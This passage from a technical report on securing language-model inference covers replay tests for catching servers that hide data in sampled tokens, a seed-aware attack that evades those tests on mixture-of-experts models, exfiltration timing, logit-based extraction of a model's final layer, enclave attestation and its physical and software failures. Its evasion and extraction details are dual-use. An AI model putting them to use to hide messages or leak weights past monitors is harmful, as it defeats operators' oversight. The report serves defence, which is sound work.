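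The test works like a gambler who starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the server is dishonest. The gambler must place each bet before seeing the next answer, and while the server is honest, the bets don't make money on average. The gambler then has at most a 1 in 200 (0.5%) chance of ever reaching $200, which triggers the alarm. Another 0.5% covers the risk that the estimate of q was too low, bringing the total to the 1% limit mentioned earlier.

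The seed-blind attack hid 0.10 to 0.18 bits per token, more than the 0.08 that Rinberg and colleagues' method is supposed to allow. The new test caught it in all 1,000 streams for each of four models. The median alarm came after 6 answers for Llama-3.2-3B, 9 for Qwen3-32B, 10 for OLMoE-1B-7B and 14 for Qwen3-30B-A3B. No honest stream set off an alarm. The 1,000 streams reuse the same 250 answers in different combinations, so they are weaker evidence than 1,000 separate trials.

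An attacker could still steal something small before these quick alarms went off. Assuming its answers had the same average length as the honest ones, the attacker could have sent roughly 130 to 740 bits before the median alarm. On three of the four models, that is enough to send a 256-bit encryption key.

### An attacker who knows the seed

An intruder with full control of the server may well find the seeds there. With them, the intruder can work out which token the checker expects and how close the runner-up was, then return a different token only at near-ties, where honest servers also produce mismatches. This hides less data in the output, but the mismatches look much more like rounding error.

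Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues tested this attack at three strengths. The table shows the hidden bits per token, followed by the share of streams that set off an alarm within 250 answers:

| Model | Weakest attack | Middle | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0069 bits: 0% | 0.0182 bits: 46% | 0.0357 bits: 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0103 bits: 6% | 0.0258 bits: 100% | 0.0474 bits: 100% |
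| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.0096 bits: 0% | 0.0238 bits: 0% | 0.0464 bits: 2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.0068 bits: 0% | 0.0165 bits: 0% | 0.0304 bits: 0% |

The test almost never worked on the last two models, both mixtures of experts. Their honest answers contain wide mismatches more often, which raises q, and the attack doesn't add enough of them to push their rate above q. Waiting longer might not help, because the evidence grows on average only if that rate exceeds q. Other mixtures of experts may behave differently, so operators should measure their own.

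More data from honest servers would probably make the test more sensitive. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues estimated q from only 125 answers per model. Even if none of those answers had a wide mismatch, their method would set q at 5.6%, because a sample that small can't rule out a rate that high. With 1,250 answers and no wide mismatches, q would be about 0.6%. More data wouldn't help where honest servers do produce many wide mismatches.

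Hiding the seeds from the server would be a better defence. An operator could run the sampler in a separate, protected process, or have a trusted machine generate the random numbers for each token only after the server has committed to the previous token. The extra messages add complexity and some delay. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues don't assume that the seeds would stay secret if an attacker took over the server completely, which seems wise.

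### How long a theft would take

The strongest undetected attacks in the table hide only a few hundredths of a bit per token. Whether that matters depends on what the intruder wants to steal. At 0.0258 bits per token, the middle rate for Qwen3-32B, the sums are:

1 TB of weights: 8 × 10¹² bits / 0.0258 ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens

One 256-bit key: 256 bits / 0.0258 ≈ 10,000 tokens

If a very large service produces 10¹² tokens a day (an assumed figure), leaking the weights takes 310 days. Leaking the key takes about 22 answers of the length used in the experiment. The median alarm at this rate came after 85 answers, so the test would detect the attack well after the key had leaked but long before all the weights had leaked.

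Rinberg and colleagues describe an intruder who copies an encrypted backup of the weights from a less protected system and then needs only the key to read it. Backup keys should therefore never be on an inference server, and the operator should change keys when a model moves from training to serving.

The 310-day estimate could be too optimistic. A thief may not need the full 1 TB. If the weights use 16 bits each, compressing them to about 4.5 bits, as described earlier, would cut the time to 87 days and still leave the thief with a useful model. On OLMoE, the strongest attack hid 0.0464 bits per token and almost always escaped detection. At that rate, stealing the full weights would take 172 days and stealing the compressed ones about 48. Those rates come from much smaller models, so they are only a rough guide.

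However, this calculation assumes that the thief receives every answer the service produces. Answers go only to the customers who request them, so the thief's accomplices would have to request all 3.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens themselves, which would cost $3.1 billion at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens. If nobody checked the answers and each token could carry 16 bits, the cost would be about $5 million. Replay may therefore protect the weights more by making theft expensive and conspicuous than by making it slow. A thief could avoid the cost by using stolen accounts, which is a good reason to verify the identity of the largest customers and investigate sudden jumps in their usage.

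The price does nothing to protect small secrets, since 10,000 tokens would cost ten cents.

### Running the checks

An operator can replay a random sample of answers instead of all of them. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one, and a sample of about 12,460 should include at least 100. Replaying a smaller share of answers delays the alarm. If the operator replays one answer in a hundred, an attack that the test catches after 14 replayed answers would get about 1,400 answers out first, which is still very little data compared with the weights.

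Making the servers more consistent also helps, because honest variation hides the attack. Rinberg and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini the same question 1,000 times with the same seed and arranged the answers as a branching tree. About 5% of the points in the tree had more than one continuation, compared with 0.2% for Llama-3.1-8B on their own lightly loaded server. Batch-invariant kernels should reduce this variation on a busy server, though they slow down inference, as described earlier. Rinberg and colleagues also suggest a fixed rule for near-ties between tokens, such as always taking the one that comes first alphabetically, so that the checker can predict the choice.

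The verification server also holds a copy of the weights, so the same intruder might attack it. But it can be slow, run simple code and send out little more than a pass or fail, so the operator can set a much lower egress limit for it than for an inference server. A separate team could run it using an older version of the software that the intruder has had no chance to alter.

When an alarm goes off, a new engine version or a faulty GPU may be a more likely cause than a thief. Before accusing anyone, the operator can take the affected server out of service, preserve its logs and replay its requests elsewhere. If the traffic is especially sensitive, the operator can hold back answers until they pass the check and regenerate any that fail, but this makes every user wait.

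Replay also reduces users' privacy, because the operator has to keep their prompts and answers until the check is finished. An operator could decide at random whether to check each answer as soon as it leaves the server, keep only the selected conversations, and delete them if the check finds nothing suspicious. To follow up suspicious tokens without exposing users' names, Rinberg and colleagues suggest counting each account's suspicious tokens under a temporary pseudonym and reviewing the account only when its count passes a set limit.

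### Learning weights through the public interface

An attacker can recover a small part of some models without breaking into anything. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024). The last layer of a language model turns a vector h into a logit for every token by multiplying it by a matrix of weights, W:

z = W × h

The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, but h has only a few thousand numbers, so only some combinations of logits can occur. If there were three tokens and h had two numbers, each set of logits would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. Someone who collects enough sets of logits can find out how many numbers h has and recover W, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

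Commercial interfaces didn't show all the logits, but some showed the probabilities of the top few tokens and let users raise the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use this to learn the probabilities of a few more tokens with each request. For less than $20, the researchers recovered the whole matrix from each of two older OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage. They also found the length of h in GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had kept secret, and estimated that recovering that model's full matrix would cost less than $2,000.

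The attack recovers only one layer, which isn't enough to run the model. In a model with 70 billion weights, a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and 8,192 numbers in h, that layer has about 1 billion weights, or 1.5% of the total. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers told them about the attack. One simple defence is to stop users from raising tokens' scores and seeing probabilities in the same request. The attack can still work without probabilities, but it needs many more requests.

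Providers now reveal less about token probabilities. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues report that in August 2026, Anthropic's main interface had no field for them, OpenAI didn't list them as a feature of GPT-5.6, and Google was phasing them out for Gemini 3 models. Withholding these probabilities also makes hidden data harder to steal, because the accomplice in their experiments needed them to read the message. An attacker could still use a slower method that needs only the text.

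None of these measures stops a competitor from training another model on the answers. This is called *distillation*, and it copies much of the model's behaviour without copying its weights. Replay can't detect it, because the server is sending exactly the answers it should. The operator has to look at the requests instead, and limit how many answers one customer can collect.

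## Running inference in hardware-protected enclaves

Egress limits and replay slow a thief down, but anyone who controls an inference server's operating system can still copy the weights and the users' prompts from its memory. A *trusted execution environment*, or *enclave*, is a part of a machine that the hardware isolates from all other software, including the operating system, and from the people who run the machine. A developer can use one to run its weights on somebody else's computers without revealing them, and an operator can use one to process prompts that its own staff can't read. An enclave may protect only the weights or only the prompts.

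### From locked weights to a private answer

In current servers, the enclave is usually a whole virtual machine. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that never leaves the chip, so a host that reads it gets only scrambled data. Intel's version is called TDX, and AMD's is called SEV-SNP.

The GPU needs its own protection because it holds the weights and does most of the computation. According to *Mind the Trust Gap*, by Biderman, Narayan and Ré, NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to offer such protection. In its confidential mode, the H100 encrypts the data it exchanges with the CPU and blocks outside access to its memory. Sources differ on whether the data in that memory are also encrypted. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open design for private inference, says they are. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, describes GPUs of this kind as keeping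 unencrypted data in private memory.

Encryption is no use if the software inside the enclave is malicious, so the hardware also has to identify that software. As the machine starts, it calculates a hash of each program before running it, then signs the hashes with a key rooted in the chip. This signed statement is called an *attestation*. In a design that protects both weights and prompts, a request goes through these steps:

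1. The enclave generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
2. The hardware signs an attestation that covers the software's hashes and the new public key.
3. A key server, which can unlock the encrypted weights, compares the hashes with those of approved software. If they match, it encrypts the weight key with the enclave's public key and sends it.
4. The enclave decrypts the weights and loads them into the GPU.
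5. The user's software checks an attestation too, agrees on a secret key with the enclave and sends the encrypted prompt.
6. The enclave decrypts the prompt, runs the model and encrypts the answer.

The attestation has to cover the public key. Otherwise an attacker between the user and the server could pass on a genuine attestation with a different key, and then decrypt the prompt. In *OpenPcc*, the user's software calculates

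SHA-512(verifier's random number, followed by the enclave's public key)

and compares the result with a value in the signed attestation. If an attacker has swapped the key, the two values differ and the software sends nothing.

### Hiding weights from the host, and prompts from the operator

The secrecy of the weights depends mainly on who controls the key server. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to keep the key. The cloud provider's key service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the developer's administrator account can edit the service's rules and decrypt the weights without using an enclave. A key server on the developer's own machine avoids that, but the developer has to build it securely and check attestations correctly. Generating and keeping the key inside an enclave, which RAND's two highest security levels effectively require, is the hardest option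 to build because some enclaves have no permanent storage.

When a developer retires an enclave program, it also has to remove the program's hashes from the key server's approved list. Suppose the developer replaced the program because of a security flaw. The hardware will still produce a valid attestation for the old version, so if the old hashes are still approved, an attacker can start that version, wait for the key server to send the weight key and exploit the flaw.

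To keep prompts private from the operator, the user's software has to encrypt them directly to an enclave. If the encryption ends at an ordinary gateway instead, the operator can read every prompt there, however well the GPU is protected.

| Design choice | Weights hidden from the host | Prompts hidden from the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing the weight key only after attestation | Essential | No effect |
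| Encrypting prompts directly to the enclave | No effect | Essential |
| Letting outsiders inspect and rebuild the enclave's software | Useful when the host builds it | Essential, because the operator usually builds it |
| Sending requests through another company's relay | No effect | Hides who sent a prompt, but not its text |

Anthropic's design protects model weights more than prompts. *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) explains that the API server decrypts each prompt, processes it and encrypts it again for the inference server. The company calls the API server's security equally important but doesn't describe it. On the inference server, only a small program called the loader can decrypt data and use the GPU or other accelerator. The loader accepts only signed programs, and the signing system ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code. Engineers can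 therefore change the rest of the inference server often without giving it access to the weights.

Not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing, so Anthropic still relied on its cloud providers to secure the buildings and the *hypervisor*, the software that separates virtual machines. The company presented the design as early research.

A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it corresponds to. An operator that publishes its source code but builds the program itself could add a few lines that log prompts. A *reproducible build* produces exactly the same file no matter who runs it, so outsiders can compile the published source and compare hashes. Every stage has to be reproducible, including the packaging of the final image.

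### What outsiders can check

Apple, Google and Meta run private inference for consumers. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that their users still have to trust hardware makers, the companies that relay the traffic and the systems that look for abuse.

| System | What outsiders can check | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | The software images, which Apple publishes in a public log | Apple's own chips and certificates, and the build process |
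| Google's Private AI Compute | Attestations from the hardware | The software, because Google publishes neither its source nor the finished programs |
| WhatsApp's Private Processing | An audit by Trail of Bits | The hardware makers, the relay's operator and the abuse checks |
| OpenPcc | The source code of a research prototype | Intel's and NVIDIA's attestations, and the machine image until its build is reproducible |

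The entries for Apple and Google are based on *OpenPcc*, which describes a competing design. *OpenPcc* mainly criticizes both companies for running the service and also vouching for the hardware, although its comparison table gives Google full marks for separating the two roles. The paper gives its own design full marks on all seven criteria, including reproducible builds and user anonymity. But according to its section on future work, the prototype has no reproducible image, public log or relay to hide users' internet addresses.

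The prototype's checks could be stricter too. The user's software accepts a processor whose security updates are out of date. It also downloads the key for checking an attestation from an address given in the attestation itself. Anyone who reuses the code should make sure it accepts only Intel's address there. Otherwise, an attacker could supply a forged attestation and a matching key.

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had made private inference generally available by late November 2026. Faisal's *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing Private Inference with a small group of business customers on November 25. OpenAI says that prompts and answers stay encrypted while attested hardware processes them and that customers can verify this independently. It has given no date for a wider release and has not announced a price, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI测试“私密推理*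 (2026).

The smaller Canadian company Cohere added confidential computing earlier, in September 2026, to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer separate servers, according to *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference so even Cohere cannot see* (Kerner, 2026). Cohere plans to publish the whole serving stack so that auditors can check whether it logs or leaks data. Until it does, customers have much less to compare an attestation with.

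### How much slower it runs

The GPU computes at normal speed inside an enclave. Most of the delay comes from encrypting data and instructions as they pass between the CPU and the GPU, so larger models, which spend more time computing, slow down by a smaller percentage. If encryption adds 0.5 milliseconds to each step, a model that needs 2 milliseconds per step becomes 25% slower, while one that needs 25 milliseconds becomes only 2% slower.

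Two studies each measured the effect on a single H100. Biderman and colleagues used an AMD processor in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and *OpenPcc* used an Intel processor with vLLM.

| Test | Model size | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biderman and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Batches of 4 to 16 | About 28.5% |
| Biderman and colleagues | 8 billion | Batches of 4 to 16 | About 4.6% |
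| Biderman and colleagues | 32 billion | Average over batches of 1 to 128, with 256-token prompts and 48-token answers | 0.3% fewer requests per second |
| OpenPcc | 8 billion | Batches of 1 to 64, with prompts of 32 to 1,024 tokens and 128-token answers | Median of 6.7% for the first token and 3.8% for later ones |

These results are good, but a busy operator may not match them. Biderman and colleagues found that the overhead rose considerably at batches of 32 or more, sizes they consider unusual for chat, though the batch in the earlier four-GPU example held 57 requests. The worst result in *OpenPcc* was a 28.9% longer wait for the first token, with the shortest prompt and a batch of one.

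*OpenPcc* also measures the enclave's overhead against a slow baseline, the researchers' gateway running without an enclave. With 1,024-token prompts and a batch of 64, vLLM produced 63 tokens a second for each user when it ran directly, but only 26 behind that gateway. With a faster gateway, the milliseconds the enclave adds would be a larger share of the total time.

Attestation took about two seconds in the Intel test and two to six seconds in Azure. A server can reuse the result for a few minutes. At 88 tokens a second, one stream of 128-token answers completes about 206 requests in five minutes, so reusing a two-second attestation for that long adds an average of about 10 milliseconds per request.

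Neither test covered a model split over several GPUs, which is how operators run the largest models. The connections between those GPUs need protection too. With tensor parallelism, the GPUs running an 80-layer model typically exchange partial results 160 times per token. If protection added 10 microseconds to each exchange (an assumed figure), each token would take 1.6 milliseconds longer, or about 6% at 40 tokens a second. The attestation must also cover every GPU. NVIDIA has a method for this that includes the switches between the chips, but *OpenPcc* doesn't yet use it. An operator should test its own model on the full set of GPUs before relying on results from a single GPU.

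Losing the prompt cache could add more overhead than encryption. *OpenPcc* erases a request's KV cache before the answer leaves the server, so a follow-up question about an 8,000-token contract would require repeating the whole prefill. An enclave could instead keep a separate cache for each user in protected memory. This would allow reuse within a user's chat but keep prompt data on the server longer.

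### Physical access and the makers' keys

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* excludes physical attacks and side channels from the threats its confidential mode protects against. This is a serious limitation for users who want to hide prompts from the operator, because the operator, or the data centre it rents from, has physical access to the machine.

In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail, on servers with DDR5 memory. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they recorded the encrypted data passing between the processor and its memory. The encryption always turns the same data at the same address into the same scrambled value, so patterns remain visible. The researchers used these patterns to recover keys that Intel machines use to sign attestations. Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks were outside the protection they promise.

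A stolen attestation key is worse than one exposed machine because its holder can sign a statement that an ordinary computer is a genuine enclave, then collect the weight keys or prompts sent to it. The key server can reduce this risk by accepting only chips listed as belonging to machines in guarded buildings. This works well for a developer that rents servers from a reputable cloud company, but it helps a user who distrusts the operator less, since the operator probably keeps the list.

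A remote intruder can't carry out this kind of attack, so enclaves protect weights from hackers more convincingly than they protect prompts from a determined operator. They still make it much harder for the operator to spy on users, because doing so would require tampering with hardware instead of opening a log.

Users also have to trust the chip makers. If an attacker stole the keys behind a maker's attestations, no check that relied on them could be trusted. When the chip maker and the service operator are separate companies, breaking the protection at least requires both to fail or cooperate, whereas Apple makes the chips and runs the service. But the separation is only partial. In *OpenPcc*, one Intel service signs the combined statement for the processor and the GPU, so the user depends on that service for both.

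### Failures in November 2026

Encryption doesn't protect against flaws in the software that an enclave is supposed to run. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how NEAR AI, a company that sells private inference, discovered this between November 6 and 8, 2026. The company served models inside its enclaves with SGLang, which has an administrative route for updating weights. That route can run code contained in incoming data, much like the pickled messages described earlier. NEAR AI had never set the route's password, and a bug in its own proxy let an outside attacker reach the route and run malicious code inside the enclave. The attestation could still be correct, because it identified the vulnerable software that NEAR AI had meant to run.

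Volunteer reviewers had come close to preventing the attack. A company called teemoon had been reporting since August that the control routes had no password, but it missed the route that could run code and the flaw in the proxy.

At Phala, another such provider, the breached server was running in a mode that developers use to bypass the enclave. The attacker also needed a way into Phala's monitoring dashboard, which the enclave didn't protect. OpenRouter, which distributes requests among hosts, had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day but sent none after November 11.

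The third case involved encryption that users believed was end to end. Venice resells private inference from other companies. A researcher known as KTibow found that the key for encrypting the answer travelled outside the encrypted part of the request, and that Venice's server rewrote that key with every request. An insider could substitute another key and read the answer. Four volunteer reviews of this code since March, including one by Miller, had missed the problem.

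These companies are much smaller than OpenAI or Apple, and Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software they use, so the incidents are weak evidence of how often a well-funded system would fail. They do show that an audit has to check more than whether the attestation is valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend putting very little software in the enclave, but a modern inference engine has a lot of code and many dependencies. Anthropic's loader keeps much of that code out of the enclave by running most of the engine outside it.

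### Watching for misuse without reading prompts

An operator that can't read prompts has much less evidence for diagnosing faults. Privacy controls had already slowed Anthropic's search for its three bugs in 2025. An enclave also disables debuggers and memory dumps, so engineers can't inspect the running program when answers go wrong. They may have to rely on counters, invented test prompts and examples that customers choose to share.

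Monitoring for abuse is harder still, because some attacks become visible only over several requests. Someone planning a cyberattack might ask a series of questions that each look like ordinary research. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Many organizations can't accept such a rule, and companies can also be forced to produce stored conversations in lawsuits. OpenAI had to produce 20 million users' chats in a copyright case brought by the New York Times.

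OpenAI began to introduce Private Safety Processing in September 2026. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its automated checks, which can compare related requests without showing them to staff. The content stays on the customer's systems, or on OpenAI's systems encrypted with keys that the customer controls. When the checks find a possible threat, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI learns only the threat's category and severity. As an exception, OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legal reporting.

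Anthropic took a similar direction with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which 凤凰网科技 says stores data in the customer's own cloud account and sends alerts to the customer without review by Anthropic's staff. It had reached business customers in beta by late November, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026). The system controls who keeps and reads the stored data, but doesn't by itself put the model in an enclave.

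Such checks should work reasonably well when the customer is honest and one of its employees or agents misbehaves. If the customer is the attacker, it receives the alerts and can learn what to avoid. OpenAI can still suspend the account, but its staff can't read the conversation to find out whether the alarm was false. The customer can offer evidence on appeal, but it will choose what to show. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Tetali lists appeals and incident handling among the unsolved problems.

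Anthropic has suggested another safeguard, in which the loader runs a request only if a safety classifier has signed it. If the classifier's code is open, a user could check that it sends out only a verdict. Replay normally needs a log of prompts and seeds, which would defeat the purpose of hiding them, but a second enclave could hold the log, replay the answers and report only whether they matched.

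### When an enclave is worth it

An enclave does not fix most of the faults in a serving stack. If many users share an enclave, a kernel bug can still give one user another's result. A network observer can still see the size and timing of packets, and a stranger can still time a shared cache. Wrong templates, damaged weights and faulty compilers still produce bad answers, even when the software has a valid attestation. The attestation may not identify the model, because the same loader can run many different weights. A customer who wants to know which model answered needs a system whose attestation also includes a hash of the weights.

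Enclaves are most worth using when a developer puts valuable weights in someone else's data centre. The largest models probably lose only a small share of their speed, and the host's staff can no longer copy the weights with ordinary administrative tools. A network of guarded machines and a carefully controlled key server add to the protection that encryption provides. The developer still needs limits on outgoing data, because an attacker who finds a bug inside the enclave can read everything there.

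Hospitals, banks and law firms may also find the cost worthwhile if they couldn't otherwise use a hosted model. They should first consider running an open model on their own machines, since they then wouldn't have to trust an outside operator. For everyday chat, deleting logs promptly and separating users' caches would remove more common risks for less money.

Before sending anything confidential, a customer can test whether its own software enforces the checks. The provider can set up three deliberately bad servers: one with altered software, one in debug mode and one with outdated firmware. The customer's software should refuse to send a prompt to any of them.
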